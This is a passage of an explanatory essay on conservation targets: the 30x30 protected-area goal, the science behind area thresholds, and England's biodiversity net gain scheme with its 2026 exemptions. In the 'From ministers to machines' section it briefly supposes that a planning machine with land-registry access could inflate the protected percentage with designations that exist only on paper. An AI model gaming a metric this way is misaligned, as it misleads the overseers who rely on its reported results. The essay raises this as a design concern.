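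Oscar Venter and colleagues (2018), in *Bias in protected-area location*, compared older protected areas with those that governments created between 2004 and 2014 to see whether site selection had improved. Both groups followed the availability of poor farmland rather than the distribution of threatened animals. The new areas gave adequate protection to 85 threatened vertebrate species that had lacked it. The same amount of land could have done so for about 3,000 if governments had chosen sites for that purpose.

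Governments have repeated the pattern in rivers and at sea. According to Protected Planet, 31 per cent of the world's smallest headwater streams run through protected or conserved areas, but less than 1 per cent of its largest rivers do. Headwaters tend to be in remote hills, while towns grow up along big rivers. In *Reinventing residual reserves in the sea* (2015), Rodolphe Devillers and colleagues found that Australia's new national marine reserves would make almost no difference to most existing uses of the ocean. They expected governments to keep choosing places where protection would change little as long as success was measured in square kilometres.

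Devillers and colleagues also found a better example in Australia, the 2004 rezoning of the Great Barrier Reef. Officials set a minimum share for strict protection in each of the reef's many habitat regions, so they could no longer make up for neglecting one region by protecting more of another. There was much less bias as a result, although some remained within regions. Because the rezoning also used thresholds, the weakness of the national reserves came more from what officials chose to count than from having a threshold.

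Lack of space is also a weak excuse for leaving Key Biodiversity Areas unprotected. All the known sites together cover about 22 million square kilometres, less than a quarter of the roughly 95 million that governments still had to add in 2024 to reach 30 per cent on land and at sea. Yet 32 per cent of the sites had no protection at all, and growth in their coverage had slowed over the previous decade.

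Putting reserves in remote places can be reasonable. A forest that nobody threatens today may have a road through it in 20 years, and protecting it early is cheaper than buying out a plantation later. Large intact areas also support animals that need a lot of room. But this argument depends on the protection lasting until the threat arrives, and on governments protecting some threatened places in the meantime.

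### What difference protection makes

Siting also makes it harder to judge whether protection works. Suppose a mountain reserve loses 1 per cent of its forest over ten years while the unprotected lowlands around it lose 10 per cent. The reserve seems to have saved 9 per cent of its forest. But if similar mountain land without protection lost only 2 per cent, the reserve saved about 1 per cent, and the other 8 per cent would have survived without protection because the land is steep. Researchers therefore compare each protected place with an unprotected one of similar height, steepness and distance from a road.

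In *Global protected area impacts* (2011), Joppa and Pfaff compared protected land with similar unprotected land in 147 countries. Protection reduced the clearing of natural land in about three-quarters of them. But in about four-fifths of the countries, matching the land in this way cut the apparent effect by half or more. The effect was smallest on steep land far from roads and cities, where governments had put many of their reserves.

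Results for other outcomes are less encouraging. Jonas Geldmann and colleagues (2019) compared more than 12,000 protected areas with matched unprotected land, using an index that combines human pressures such as farming and night lights. Between 1995 and 2010, the protected areas were on average no better at limiting these pressures than the matched land. Hannah Wauchope and colleagues (2022) compared waterbird numbers before and after protection, at protected sites and at similar unprotected ones. They found mixed effects overall, but better results at sites managed for waterbirds.

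Researchers can only match places on things they can measure. A government may have chosen a site because local people already wanted to protect it, for example, and data on slope would not show that. Even so, these studies make a strong case that the value of a square kilometre of protected area for nature depends on the threat to the place and on what its managers do, neither of which affects the percentage protected.

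Most of this evidence predates the Framework, so it can't show that 30x30 caused the bias. Governments favoured cheap land long before anyone proposed protecting 30 per cent, but a larger area target gives them more reason to continue, particularly when the deadline is close and the remaining land is expensive.

### Whose land counts

Land that looks empty on a map is often inhabited, and critics of area targets fear that governments will meet the targets by taking land from communities that have lived there for generations but hold no formal title. In 2009 Kenya's forest service ordered the Ogiek, a traditionally hunter-gatherer people, to leave the Mau Forest within 30 days, and the government defended the eviction as a way to protect a water catchment. The African Court on Human and Peoples' Rights ruled in 2017 that Kenya had violated the Ogiek's rights. It did not accept conservation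 as a justification, because the government had not shown that the Ogiek were to blame for the damage to the forest.

That case had nothing to do with 30x30, and the condition on rights in Target 3 covers communities' "traditional territories". The worry is whether that condition will be enforced, because a minister's progress on area appears in a public database every month, while almost nobody reports on whether communities had a fair say. National governments and other state bodies run the vast majority of protected and conserved areas.

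Supporters of Indigenous land rights reply that the target could help communities if governments recognized their land instead of taking it. Protected Planet estimates that Indigenous and traditional territories outside protected and conserved areas cover at least 13.6 per cent of the world's land. Adding these territories to the 18.45 per cent that governments already count would bring the total to about 32 per cent, so the world could pass 30 per cent on land without evicting anyone or creating new parks.

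This idea is attractive, but if governments counted all of this land automatically, they could bind communities to conservation rules that they never agreed to, when a community may reasonably want to build a road or expand its farms. Some territories are also in excellent ecological condition and others are not, so governments that counted the land without checking its condition would meet the target on land mainly by relabelling it. The Takitumu tribes avoided both problems by leading the review of their own forest and giving formal consent, but repeating that process across 13.6 per cent of the world's land would take a very long time.

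Secure land rights might still do more for nature than many new reserves. A community with legal title can refuse a mining company. The benefit would come from the rights, though, and a government could raise its protected percentage just as much by drawing a boundary on a map without giving the community any more power.

### From ministers to machines

A planning program that had to reach 30 per cent at the lowest cost would probably choose much the same land as governments have. In the previous section's island example, a planner with a threshold to meet chose between plans according to its other aim. Here the other aim is to avoid expense and conflict, which leads to protecting remote mountains even when neither governments nor the program act in bad faith.

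Ministers avoid expensive land partly because farmers and fishing companies object. Those objections distort the choice of sites but also protect people's livelihoods. Prices are a poor substitute for them because land under customary ownership often has no market price, so a program that selected land by price could rank a community's forest as almost free. A minister might make the same mistake, but would hear objections from the community's lawyers.

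There is also some evidence that countries are more likely to plan for a condition when it is written into the target itself. Immerzeel and colleagues compared the targets that mention Indigenous peoples and local communities with those that leave the subject to the Framework's general principles. On average, 17 per cent of countries planned to use rights or customary rules to carry out the targets that mention them, compared with 3 per cent for the others. Part of the difference comes from the subjects of the targets, since land rights matter more to creating parks than to reducing pesticides. Still, it suggests that a designer should put an important condition in the objective itself rather than rely on the system to find it in an accompanying document.

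Countries that have passed 30 per cent did so over decades and for many reasons, so their record is a poor guide to whether a machine would stop there. It also doesn't show what a machine would do if it could edit the figures. Governments already raise their totals by reporting old reserves, but each has to persuade its ministries and submit the paperwork. A machine with access to the land registry could draft a thousand designations in an afternoon that exist only on paper, and the percentage would rise just as it does for real reserves.

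## Where a threshold comes from

Some thresholds exist in nature, such as the 0°C at which water freezes. Others are chosen because people need a clear rule. A council might set a speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour so that drivers and police know what is allowed, even though driving at 51 is hardly more dangerous than driving at 49. The 30 per cent in Target 3 is much more like a speed limit than a natural level below which ecosystems fail. A speed limit can be a good one, but defending it requires people to weigh lives against journey times, a judgement that measurements of the road can't replace.

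### More land, more species

Larger areas contain more species, and ecologists have found that the number often follows a simple formula:

S = cA^z

Here *S* is the number of species and *A* is the area. The constant *c* depends on how rich in species the region is, and *z* on how quickly the number of species rises with area. A common value for *z* is 0.25. If people destroy part of a habitat, the share of species that remains is the remaining share of the area raised to the power *z*, because *c* cancels out. If 30 per cent of the area remains, the share of species that remains is 0.3^0.25, or about 74 per cent.

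| Habitat kept | Species kept | Extra species kept with one more percentage point of habitat |
|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 56 per cent | 1.4 points |
| 17 per cent | 64 per cent | 0.9 points |
| 30 per cent | 74 per cent | 0.6 points |
| 50 per cent | 84 per cent | 0.4 points |
| 70 per cent | 91 per cent | 0.3 points |

The curve flattens steadily and has no kink at 30 per cent. Keeping 30 per cent of habitat instead of 29 preserves another 0.62 per cent of the original species, and keeping 31 instead of 30 preserves another 0.61.

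A planner can also use the formula in reverse to convert a species target into an area target. Keeping 90 per cent of species would require 0.9^4, or about 66 per cent, of the habitat. But the formula gives no reason to accept losing 10 per cent of species instead of 5 or 26. Adding costs would produce a stopping point, where the next square kilometre costs more than people think its species are worth, but that point would move whenever land prices or people's values changed.

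In his 2016 book *Half-Earth*, the biologist E. O. Wilson used species-area curves to argue for protecting half the planet. *A Review of Evidence for Area-Based Conservation Targets* (Woodley, Locke and colleagues, 2019) summarizes his argument that protecting half the Earth would cover about 85 per cent of species, and that a well-chosen half would include the rare and threatened ones. The curve has no kink at 50 per cent either, so Wilson's figure also depends on how many species people will accept losing.

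These percentages are rough. Different values of *z* fit different places and groups of species, and the result for 30 per cent of habitat is 83 per cent with *z* at 0.15 and 66 per cent with *z* at 0.35. The calculation assumes that nothing survives outside the remaining habitat, although many birds and insects live on farmland. It also counts every square kilometre equally, whether it is in a species-rich valley or on a glacier. Extinctions can also happen decades after habitat is lost.

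In 2011 the ecologists Fangliang He and Stephen Hubbell argued in *Nature* that using the species–area curve in reverse to predict extinctions from habitat loss overestimates them, because the area that must be searched to find one member of a species is smaller than the area that must be destroyed to eliminate them all. Other ecologists dispute how much this matters. Corrections of this kind raise or lower the curve, but none of them makes 30 per cent a special point on it.

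### From 10 per cent to 30

Woodley and colleagues trace the earliest of the well-known targets, 10 per cent, to a world congress on national parks in 1982. Five years later a UN commission proposed 12 per cent. Both targets were meant to protect a sample of each type of ecosystem and were not based on how much land the species needed to survive. Governments then chose the Aichi figures of 17 per cent of land and 10 per cent of sea, which Woodley and colleagues call arbitrary, as interim goals that looked achievable.

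The 30 per cent figure first gained support as a target for the sea. In 2014 many delegates at another parks congress, in Sydney, argued for putting at least 30 per cent of the planet in reserves closed to fishing and other extraction, with 50 per cent protected overall. In 2016 IUCN's members passed a resolution encouraging governments to put at least 30 per cent of each marine habitat in a network of "highly protected" areas and other effective measures. The members also asked the Parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity to consider a target of 30 per cent by 2030 for highly protected marine areas.

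By 2021 the first draft of the Framework contained 30 per cent for land as well as sea, and IUCN's congress in Marseille backed that figure "at a minimum". The final agreement kept the number but not the words "highly protected", so under Target 3 a government can count lightly protected sea that the 2014 delegates would have left out of their 30 per cent.

Woodley and colleagues (2021) described the scientific support for 30 per cent as clear and the number itself as "an absolute minimum". As evidence they cited a 2019 review led by Woodley, but that review is more cautious. In it, Woodley and five co-authors found "no unequivocal answer" to how much of the Earth people should protect, and they admitted that targets of 30, 50 or 70 per cent did not rest on precise calculation. Their review is a useful guide to the literature but not a neutral one, because they were close to the campaign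 for higher targets. All six held positions with IUCN, and one of them, Harvey Locke, had co-founded Nature Needs Half, a movement to protect half the planet.

### Estimates from 8 to 80 per cent

Woodley and colleagues found 1,656 papers and examined 70 of them in detail. They concluded that the literature supports protecting at least 30 per cent of the Earth, and up to 70 per cent or more. They state at one point that no estimate falls below 30 per cent, but their table includes one of 27.9 per cent, for the land needed to cover known important sites, threatened species and each ecological region. Those who made that estimate thought it too low because they had left out many species and all of nature's benefits to people.

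The estimates vary so much largely because researchers counted different things. One study in the review divided the world into squares of about 12,000 square kilometres and calculated how many a planner would need to include every species at least once. The squares needed covered 7.7 per cent of the world's land for higher vertebrates but 74.3 per cent for plants, because so many plants grow in only one small region. Smaller squares would give lower figures, since a planner could include a species by choosing a smaller patch, but that patch might be too small for the species to survive in.

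More area usually needs protection when the goal is for species to survive as well as be present. One team estimated that about 60 per cent of land outside Antarctica would need some form of protection to minimize the extinction risk of land mammals. Another team reviewed 144 studies of marine reserves, with aims ranging from protecting species to improving fisheries. Protecting 10 per cent of the sea would have met every aim in only 3 per cent of the studies, while protecting 30 per cent would have done so in 44 per cent.

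The most cited recent figure for land is 44 per cent, or 64 million square kilometres. Allan and colleagues (2022), in *The minimum land area requiring conservation attention to safeguard biodiversity*, reached it by combining important sites, intact ecosystems and the land needed to represent the ranges of species. More than 1.8 billion people live on that land. "Conservation attention" includes land-use policies as well as protected areas, so a country could conserve 44 per cent of its land with reserves on only part of it, which weakens the figure's challenge to 30x30. But Anthropocene Magazine's *How much land is needed to stop the biodiversity crisis* (2022) notes that the model left out plants, so even 44 per cent might be too little.

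Woodley and colleagues defend 50 per cent partly as the midpoint between 30 and 70. This argument is weak because the studies addressed different questions. Averaging the land that mammals need with the land that a set of bird sites covers does not improve either estimate. The estimates are good evidence that 10 or 17 per cent is too low. They also suggest that 30 per cent is near the bottom of the defensible range, which is a reason for the words "at least" in the target.

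### Looking for tipping points

Some ecosystems may have something close to a tipping point. The Amazon forest produces much of its own rain, because its trees return water to the air and the wind carries it further inland. Woodley and colleagues cite a prediction that losing 40 per cent of the tree cover would turn the basin irreversibly into savannah, which would make 60 per cent the minimum to keep. Two other scientists put the minimum at 75 to 80 per cent because fire and climate change also weaken the forest. If either estimate is right, a government that protected 30 per cent of the forest and let the rest be cleared would lose most of the protected part too.

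Hillebrand, Donohue and colleagues (2020), in *Thresholds for ecological responses to global change do not emerge from empirical data*, looked for thresholds in 36 meta-analyses, each combining the results of many earlier studies, across many ecosystems. The meta-analyses included 4,601 measurements of how an ecosystem feature, such as plant growth, responded to a pressure such as warming or fertilizer. If ecosystems commonly tip, responses should become much more varied beyond a certain level of pressure, when some systems have tipped and others have not. The responses might also form two clusters.

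Responses changed as the pressure rose in 23 of the 36 datasets. The spread of responses changed significantly in eight, but the pattern fit a threshold in only three: the effects of land use on mammal numbers, warming on corals, and fertilizer on microbial respiration. Responses did not form two clusters in any dataset. Mostly, more pressure did more damage, and even weak pressure sometimes had large effects.

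Hillebrand and colleagues also ran their tests on simulated data with thresholds built in, and modest random variation was often enough to hide them. This suggests that managers can't count on finding a threshold in the data before they cross it. It also makes the study's results poor evidence that thresholds are rare.

In a reply, Lade and colleagues (2021) argued that pooling many cases will hide thresholds that lie at different levels, and that researchers have documented plenty of individual thresholds. They added that people can avoid crossing a threshold without knowing exactly where it is, as participants did in experiments on sharing a resource. Hillebrand and colleagues (2021) agreed that thresholds exist, but suspected that journals rarely publish case studies that find none. They also noted that the participants knew beforehand that a threshold existed and what they would lose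 by crossing it, whereas people using a real forest or fishery seldom know this.

The planetary boundaries framework, the best-known attempt to set limits for the whole Earth, deals with the uncertainty by leaving a margin. Johan Rockström and colleagues proposed it in 2009 for nine processes, including climate change, biodiversity loss and freshwater use. For each process, researchers choose something to measure, estimate the range in which serious harm might begin, and place the boundary at the cautious end. In a 2015 revision, for example, they estimated a range of 350 to 450 parts per million for carbon dioxide in the air and set the boundary at 350. For extinctions, the range was 10 to 100 a year per million species, and the boundary was 10.

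Lade and colleagues explain that researchers can base a boundary of this kind on past natural variation, a sustainable rate of harvest or expert opinion about acceptable change, rather than on a tipping point. People can also disagree about whether the world has crossed a boundary. After two researchers claimed that it had crossed the one for freshwater, *Response to comment on ‘planetary boundaries’* (2016) traced the dispute to high estimates of water flows, a different definition of water consumption and reliance on a single case study.

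### How much risk to accept

Even for a well-studied species, people have to choose a chance of survival before biologists can estimate how much area it needs. Canada's woodland caribou are very sensitive to disturbance, and the government calculated that a herd has a 60 per cent chance of surviving if at least 65 per cent of its range remains undisturbed. A 90 per cent chance would require leaving more of the range undisturbed.

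*The How-Much-Is-Enough Myth* (Wilhere 2008) makes this argument about conservation targets generally. Biologists often define the smallest viable population as one with probability *p* of surviving for *T* years, such as 95 per cent over a century. No population is certain to survive, so choosing *p* means deciding how much risk of extinction to tolerate, which Wilhere regards as an ethical judgement. The team behind one plan for the Yellowstone region admitted that they had set the targets they "felt comfortable with". Wilhere praises their honesty, since many others in the field present similar choices as scientific findings.

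Extra safety also becomes more expensive as the risk falls. Wilhere cites an estimate that raising the northern spotted owl's chance of surviving 150 years from 90 to 91 per cent would cost $1.4 billion, while raising it from 94 to 95 per cent would cost $3.8 billion. He recommends that scientists calculate results for several levels of risk, work out the costs with economists, and leave the choice to policymakers. When another group of biologists called for protecting 50 per cent of each region in 2012, Wilhere, Maguire and colleagues responded with *Conflation of values and science* (2012).

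Economists had already proposed a rule for setting a minimum when the probabilities are unknown. In 1952 Siegfried von Ciriacy-Wantrup argued for a *safe minimum standard* for renewable resources such as soil, forests and fish, to keep them from declining to a point where the loss is impossible, or far too costly, to reverse. Richard Bishop applied the idea to endangered species in 1978.

Suppose saving a rare plant costs $10 million, and the plant may turn out to be useless or yield a drug worth $1 billion. At worst, saving the plant wastes $10 million, while letting it die out loses a $1 billion drug. Someone who wants to avoid the worst case will therefore save it. Bishop added an exception for cases where the social cost is unacceptably large.

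This reasoning doesn't need probabilities, but that also means it recommends saving the plant even if the chance of a drug is one in a billion. Bishop's exception reduces this problem by letting people refuse an excessive cost, though they still have to decide what counts as excessive. The rule suits individual species better than shares of the planet, because extinction is permanent and nothing comparable happens when protection falls from 30 per cent to 29.

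### The ethics of good enough

Ethicists have long asked whether people who agree on a minimum and reach it may then stop, when they could do more good by going on. Consequentialists judge actions by their outcomes, and most hold that people should bring about the best outcome they can. In the 1980s the philosopher Michael Slote defended *satisficing consequentialism*, which requires only that an outcome be good enough. In one of his examples, a hotel manager gives a stranded family an adequate cabin for the night, free of charge, without checking whether a nicer one is empty, and Slote sees nothing wrong with that.

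The example is appealing partly because looking for a nicer cabin would take time that the manager could spend on other guests. Someone who stops for that reason may be doing the most good overall. Slote thinks stopping can be acceptable even when it does less good overall, so a fair test of his view needs a case in which the better outcome requires no sacrifice.

In *Against Satisficing Consequentialism*, Bradley (2006) argues that every version of the view fails this kind of test, because each permits people to bring about a worse outcome in order to prevent a better one. Suppose a country already protects 35 per cent of its land, and a landowner offers it a wetland as a reserve, with no disadvantage to anyone. An official who dislikes herons tears up the paperwork to block the offer. The country still protects more than 30 per cent, so if 30 per cent is good enough, the official has done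 nothing wrong, which is very hard to accept.

Some defenders allow people to fall short of the best only when doing better would require a personal sacrifice, but Bradley argues that this restriction fails too. Richard Yetter Chappell instead limits how much effort people are required to make, but says they must do as much good as they can with the effort they do make. That would condemn the official, since signing the papers is no harder than tearing them up. Slater, in *Satisficing consequentialism still doesn't satisfy*, rejects this version too. Another objection is that a limit on effort could excuse even murder, if holding back took enough willpower.

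A government can defend 30x30 without Slote's theory. If it stops at 30 per cent because the next reserve would deprive farmers of their livelihoods, it is weighing one good against another, as ordinary consequentialists do. Bradley's objection is much more damaging to a planner who, like some of those in the island example, cares only about reaching a threshold, because such a planner might also tear up the paperwork.

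### Stopping at the minimum

Conservationists worry, more practically, that people will treat a minimum as permission to neglect or destroy everything above it. Carwardine, Klein and colleagues (2009), in *Hitting the target and missing the point*, attribute this worry to confusion about what targets are for. A target to protect 30 per cent of a type of forest does not specify what happens to the other 70 per cent, which depends on land-clearing laws and how people farm.

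Carwardine and colleagues describe an Australian classification that labelled ecosystems "of concern" if less than 30 per cent of their area was left and "not of concern" if more was left. Critics complained that the scheme failed to protect the second group. Carwardine and colleagues reply that nobody meant "not of concern" as permission to clear land, but they accept that people can read it that way.

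Hillebrand and colleagues (2021) give examples of the same habit with limits on harm. When scientists recommend a range for a sustainable catch, governments tend to set fishing quotas near the top of it. Farmers often use the most pesticide allowed, even where half as much would protect the crop equally well. Although a quota sets a maximum for harm and 30x30 sets a minimum for protection, in both cases people may do as little for nature as the rule allows.

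There is little direct evidence that 30x30 has this effect, since most countries have not yet reached the level at which they could stop. Few national targets exceed 30 per cent. The global target may be discouraging countries from promising more, or 30 per cent may already be difficult for them.

The main argument for a negotiated number is that it makes governments accountable. Carwardine and colleagues write that politically chosen targets of 10 to 30 per cent "lack scientific validity", but they value targets because they are simple to explain and make progress measurable. Woodley and colleagues believe that percentage targets have led countries to do more, and they count the one for protected areas among the most successful Aichi targets.

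Visconti and colleagues, in *Protected area targets post-2020*, instead proposed targets based on outcomes, under which governments would document, retain and restore the value of every site of global importance for biodiversity. This is closer to what conservationists want, and a government could not meet it by protecting an empty ice field. But checking it would require repeated surveys of thousands of sites, whereas a journalist can compare 18 per cent with 30 per cent in seconds. Woodley and colleagues wanted both a percentage and conditions on quality, which is roughly what the Parties adopted.

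The history of the number is also some evidence against the claim that governments treat a minimum as a stopping point. In 2022 they agreed on a target of 30 per cent of the sea, more than three years before they reached the Aichi target of 10 per cent. They would have had little reason to raise the Aichi figures if they had treated them as enough.

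## Net gain and nature positive

Thirty per cent of the land is a fixed level, so people can use a map to work out how much more land is needed to reach it. Many other conservation goals concern change. Under a policy of *no net loss*, nature should be no worse off after a project than before it, and under *net gain* it should be better off. Both need a *baseline*, the state from which gains and losses are measured. A district full of wildlife and one that has lost nearly all of it could each achieve a 10 per cent gain and remain as unequal as before.

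### Making up for damage

During his 1988 presidential campaign, George H. W. Bush promised no net loss of wetlands. American regulators then applied this goal to permits, so a developer who filled in a marsh usually had to restore or create wetland elsewhere. Other governments and lenders have since adopted similar rules. The International Finance Corporation, the World Bank's arm for lending to companies, asks its borrowers for no net loss in natural habitats where feasible, and for a net gain in the most important ones.

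Developers are supposed to follow the *mitigation hierarchy*, a sequence of four steps. A company that wants to build a road through a wood, for example, should first avoid damage where it can, perhaps by choosing a route around the wood. It should then reduce any damage it can't avoid, perhaps by narrowing the road or working outside the nesting season. After construction, it should restore the ground its machines have torn up. Only then should it *offset* the remaining damage by improving nature somewhere else.

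The order matters because the later steps are less reliable. A wood that the road avoids is still there, while a newly planted one may fail, and even if it succeeds it will lack old trees for a century or more. But the hierarchy sets no amounts, such as how long a detour the company must accept before it may move on to the next step. A detour often costs more than an offset, so the company has a reason to conclude that the damage was unavoidable.

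Some offsets create or improve habitat, such as a pond dug in a bare field. Others protect existing habitat from destruction. Protecting a forest adds no trees, so it is a gain only compared with a forecast that the forest would have shrunk.

### England's 10 per cent

Parliament made net gain compulsory for most new developments in England through the Environment Act 2021. The rule has applied to major developments since February 2024 and to small sites since April 2024. As Mondaq's *New And Amended BNG Exemptions Incoming* explains, planning permission automatically carries a condition that the developer must raise biodiversity value at least 10 per cent above the site's level before development. Developers must generally maintain the habitats they count towards this gain for at least 30 years.

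To measure biodiversity value, surveyors use a formula from the UK's environment department, Defra. For woods, grassland and other habitats measured by area, Defra's *Statutory biodiversity metric (including small sites)* (2023) gives it as:

biodiversity units = area × distinctiveness × condition × strategic significance

Area is in hectares. Distinctiveness depends on habitat type and runs from 0 for a car park to 8 for the most threatened habitats. Condition runs from 1 for poor to 3 for good. Strategic significance is usually 1 but can reach 1.15 where a local nature plan calls for that habitat in that place.

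Suppose a builder buys 2 hectares of grassland with medium distinctiveness (scored 4), moderate condition (scored 2) and no special significance (scored 1). The site is worth 2 × 4 × 2 × 1 = 16 units. The builder has to deliver 10 per cent more than that, which is 17.6 units.

If houses cover 1 hectare, the other hectare still provides 8 units. The builder could improve that hectare from moderate to good condition, raising its value to 12 units. However, Defra discounts promised improvements because they may fail and will take time. If the discounts came to 20 per cent, the 4 extra units would count as 3.2, and the hectare would provide 11.2. The builder would still need 6.4 units, which could come from land elsewhere, though units from far away count for less. As a last resort, the builder could buy credits from the government.

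The formula lets quality substitute for area. A hectare of high-distinctiveness habitat (6) in good condition (3) is worth 18 units before discounts, more than the 2 hectares of ordinary grassland. If discounts halved its value, the builder would need to create almost 2 hectares, but smaller discounts would let the builder replace the grassland with a smaller area. Defra's *The Statutory Biodiversity Metric User Guide* (2024) contains no minimum ratio between the area lost and the area gained. It warns that if developers make up for a felled wood only by improving other woods, the country will have less woodland.

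Defra limits some of these exchanges. Builders can't use surplus hedgerow units to make up for a damaged stream, because hedgerows, watercourses and area habitats have separate accounts and each needs its own 10 per cent gain. A developer who destroys a rarer habitat, classed as high distinctiveness, has to replace it with the same type, while one who destroys a habitat of medium distinctiveness can use a similar one or any habitat in a higher band. These trading rules apply only up to the point of no net loss. In the grassland example they cover the first 16 units, and the last 1.6 can come from any area habitat.

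Ancient woodland and other irreplaceable habitats are excluded from the calculation. A developer who damages them has to agree separate compensation with the planning authority, so surplus units from a new meadow can't offset the loss of a medieval wood.

Defra describes the units as "a proxy for biodiversity". Cicely Marshall and colleagues (2024) tested this by comparing the scores of English sites with counts of the species living there. Sites with higher scores tended to have more plant species, but the scores were a poor guide to birds and butterflies. This is unsurprising, since surveyors score habitats largely by their vegetation. A builder could therefore deliver all 17.6 units even if the skylarks disappeared.

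### Who has to comply

The 10 per cent minimum applies only to projects the law covers, and ministers have been changing which projects those are. They consulted on new exemptions in May 2025 and received 25,024 responses, about 95 per cent of them through email campaigns by two conservation groups. They announced the main exemption that December and confirmed the details in April 2026. Defra's *Biodiversity Net Gain* (2026) reports that the first changes took effect on 6 August.

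| Type of project | Rule | Start |
|---|---|---|
| Sites of 0.2 hectares or less | exempt, unless they harm priority habitat on the site | 6 August 2026 |
| Temporary projects of up to five years | exempt on the same condition | 6 August 2026 |
| Self-build and custom-build homes | own exemption removed | 6 August 2026 |
| Other minor projects | may go straight to gains off the site | 6 August 2026 |
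| Nationally significant infrastructure | must deliver 10 per cent | 2 November 2026 |
| Homes on previously developed land, up to 1.5 hectares | exemption announced in the October Budget | awaiting a date |
| Projects mainly to help nature; improvements to parks and playing fields | exemptions planned | awaiting a date |

Ministers argue that the paperwork burdens the smallest builders most, and that councils should spend their ecologists' time on bigger schemes. Defra's *Government response and summary of responses* (2026) estimates that the exemption for small sites will cover about half of the residential permissions that previously needed a net gain, but will reduce the existing biodiversity units that developers have to compensate for by only about 12 per cent, presumably because small sites contain little habitat.

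Exempting even 12 per cent of the habitat could turn the total from a gain into a loss. Suppose the sites that the law used to cover contained 100 habitat units, which developers had to turn into 110. If 12 of those units are now exempt, developers have to turn the other 88 into 96.8. If they destroyed all the exempt habitat and replaced none of it, the total would fall by about 3 per cent, even though every project still in the scheme had achieved its 10 per cent gain. Developers would have to keep just over a quarter of the exempt habitat to bring the total back to 100. Some surely will keep habitat, and councils can still refuse projects that would do significant harm, but the calculation also leaves out projects that were already exempt.

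According to RSPB's *UK Government weakens biodiversity rules in favour of developers* (2026), about 86 per cent of planning applications claimed an exemption in the net gain scheme's first year. The RSPB, a bird conservation charity, says that developers widely abuse the exemption for projects that barely affect habitat, because they can declare for themselves that they qualify. The 86 per cent figure doesn't establish abuse, since some projects, such as turning a shop into a café, have no habitat to replace. But it does show how heavily the scheme relies on honest declarations.

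The charity also objects to the planned exemption for previously developed land, which can be richer in wildlife than an intensively farmed field. It cites Canvey Wick, a former oil refinery site that is now home to 3,200 species. The Legal 500's *Autumn Budget 2026* (2026) notes that the government has not yet published its full response on this exemption or a timetable.

Others have criticized the reasoning behind the August changes. *BNG Update* (2026), by the English law firm Thomson Snell & Passmore, reports that the government's Regulatory Policy Committee judged the impact assessment not fit for purpose, partly because officials hadn't explained why the balance between business and the environment had changed since the scheme began. CIEEM, the professional body for ecologists, concludes in *Government confirms forthcoming changes to Biodiversity Net Gain rules* that the reforms mainly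 reduce burdens on developers.

A sharp threshold also gives people a reason to arrange their applications so that they are exempt. Readers of Defra's blog asked whether developers could withdraw an application and resubmit it after 6 August to avoid the requirement, and officials referred them to their councils or lawyers. A landowner with 0.4 hectares has an incentive to apply for each half separately.

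Ministers also came close to turning the 10 per cent minimum into a maximum. The Act requires "at least" 10 per cent, and some councils had asked for more. In August 2026 the government published a national planning policy that told councils not to do so. The Lifescape Project, a rewilding charity, threatened to go to court. Its *Lifescape secures significant clarifications from the Government* reports that the government's lawyers accepted that the policy can't change the Act and that councils may still give weight to higher local requirements. But the wording remains in the policy, and a cautious council may well follow it.

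### What evaluators have found

The English scheme is too young for anyone to know whether the promised habitats will mature, but evidence from elsewhere gives reason for caution. Sophus zu Ermgassen and colleagues (2019) searched more than 15,000 articles on no-net-loss policies and found only 32 reports with observed ecological results. About a third of the policies and offsets achieved no net loss, mostly in wetlands, and most of the studies measured success by area alone. None of the four forest studies found success, although about two-thirds of the world's offsets were in forests.

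Zu Ermgassen and colleagues (2021) examined developers' promises in English councils that had adopted net gain early. The projects would reduce the area of non-urban habitat by 34 per cent, and developers planned to compensate with smaller areas of better habitat that would mature years later. The formula allows this exchange of area for quality. It may be a good exchange if the better habitat appears, but that is still a forecast when the existing habitat is destroyed.

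About 95 per cent of the promised units were on or next to the building site, where the developers would manage them. Councils had little capacity to check these gains and limited power to enforce them. In a similar later study, Emily Rampling and colleagues (2024) estimated that 27 per cent of promised units were at risk for this reason. Off-site gains are easier to track because they go on a public register.

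For *Lost Nature*, Kiera Chapman and colleagues (2024) visited 42 new English housing estates and looked for the ecological features that planning conditions required. They found 53 per cent of them, and only 34 per cent excluding newly planted trees. Builders most often left out small items such as bird boxes and gaps in fences for hedgehogs. The estates predate compulsory net gain, which requires developers to submit a formal plan. Compliance may since have improved, but councils still have to send someone to check the sites.

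The most encouraging result comes from Ambatovy, a nickel and cobalt mine in Madagascar. Its owners cleared rainforest for the mine and paid to slow deforestation by small-scale farmers at four other sites. Katie Devenish and colleagues (2022) compared those sites with similar forest elsewhere, under more than a hundred sets of assumptions, and concluded that the offsets were on course to prevent as much deforestation as the mine had caused. The company seems to have kept its promise of no net loss, even though Madagascar still had less forest than before the mine opened.

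### Gains against a forecast

Suppose that nature in a region stands at 100 on an agreed scale today, and forecasters expect it to fall to 80 by 2040. The government introduces a policy, and the 2040 level is 85 instead. That is 5 points above the forecast but 15 below today's level, so a minister could truthfully announce a net gain while the number of local bird species kept falling.

The forecast is the right comparison for judging whether the policy worked, just as researchers judge a reserve by comparing it with similar unprotected land. But a policy can work and still leave nature in decline, so "better than the forecast" is a weak goal for a government that has promised to halt the loss. Ambatovy's offsets, for example, succeeded because the forest they protected would otherwise have shrunk.

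A forecast is also easy to bias. Martine Maron and colleagues (2015) found in *Locking in loss* that Australian offset policies implied, on average, that vegetation would disappear or deteriorate by more than 4.2 per cent a year without protection. This was over five times the recent rate of loss in the worst-performing state.

At a loss rate of 4.2 per cent a year, 100 hectares of forest would shrink to about 42 in 20 years, so a company that protected it could claim to have saved 58 hectares and clear 58 somewhere else. At a fifth of that rate, the forest would have lost only about 15 hectares without protection. The company would report no net loss, but there would be about 43 hectares less forest than if there had been neither a project nor an offset.

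England avoids this problem by measuring a site's gain against its state before development, but this baseline has its own weaknesses. When a builder pays to restore a meadow, the improvement counts as a gain even if the landowner would have restored it anyway. A landowner could also clear a site before the survey to lower its score. To prevent this, Parliament requires surveyors to use the site's earlier value if someone has degraded it without permission since 30 January 2020. If no evidence remains of a felled wood's type, Defra's rules treat it as a wood of high distinctiveness.

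Setting the required gain as a percentage of a site's existing biodiversity also means that developers owe the least where the least remains. Ten per cent of zero is zero, so a builder who replaces a car park owes no units, even though a bare site may be the cheapest place to bring wildlife back.

### Tying compensation to a final level

Jeremy Simmonds and colleagues (2020) proposed tying compensation to specific targets. A government would first set a target for each habitat or species, such as doubling the area of heathland. It would then require enough compensation from each project to contribute that project's share towards the target. In a simple version, the developer's compensation ratio is the target amount divided by the present amount.

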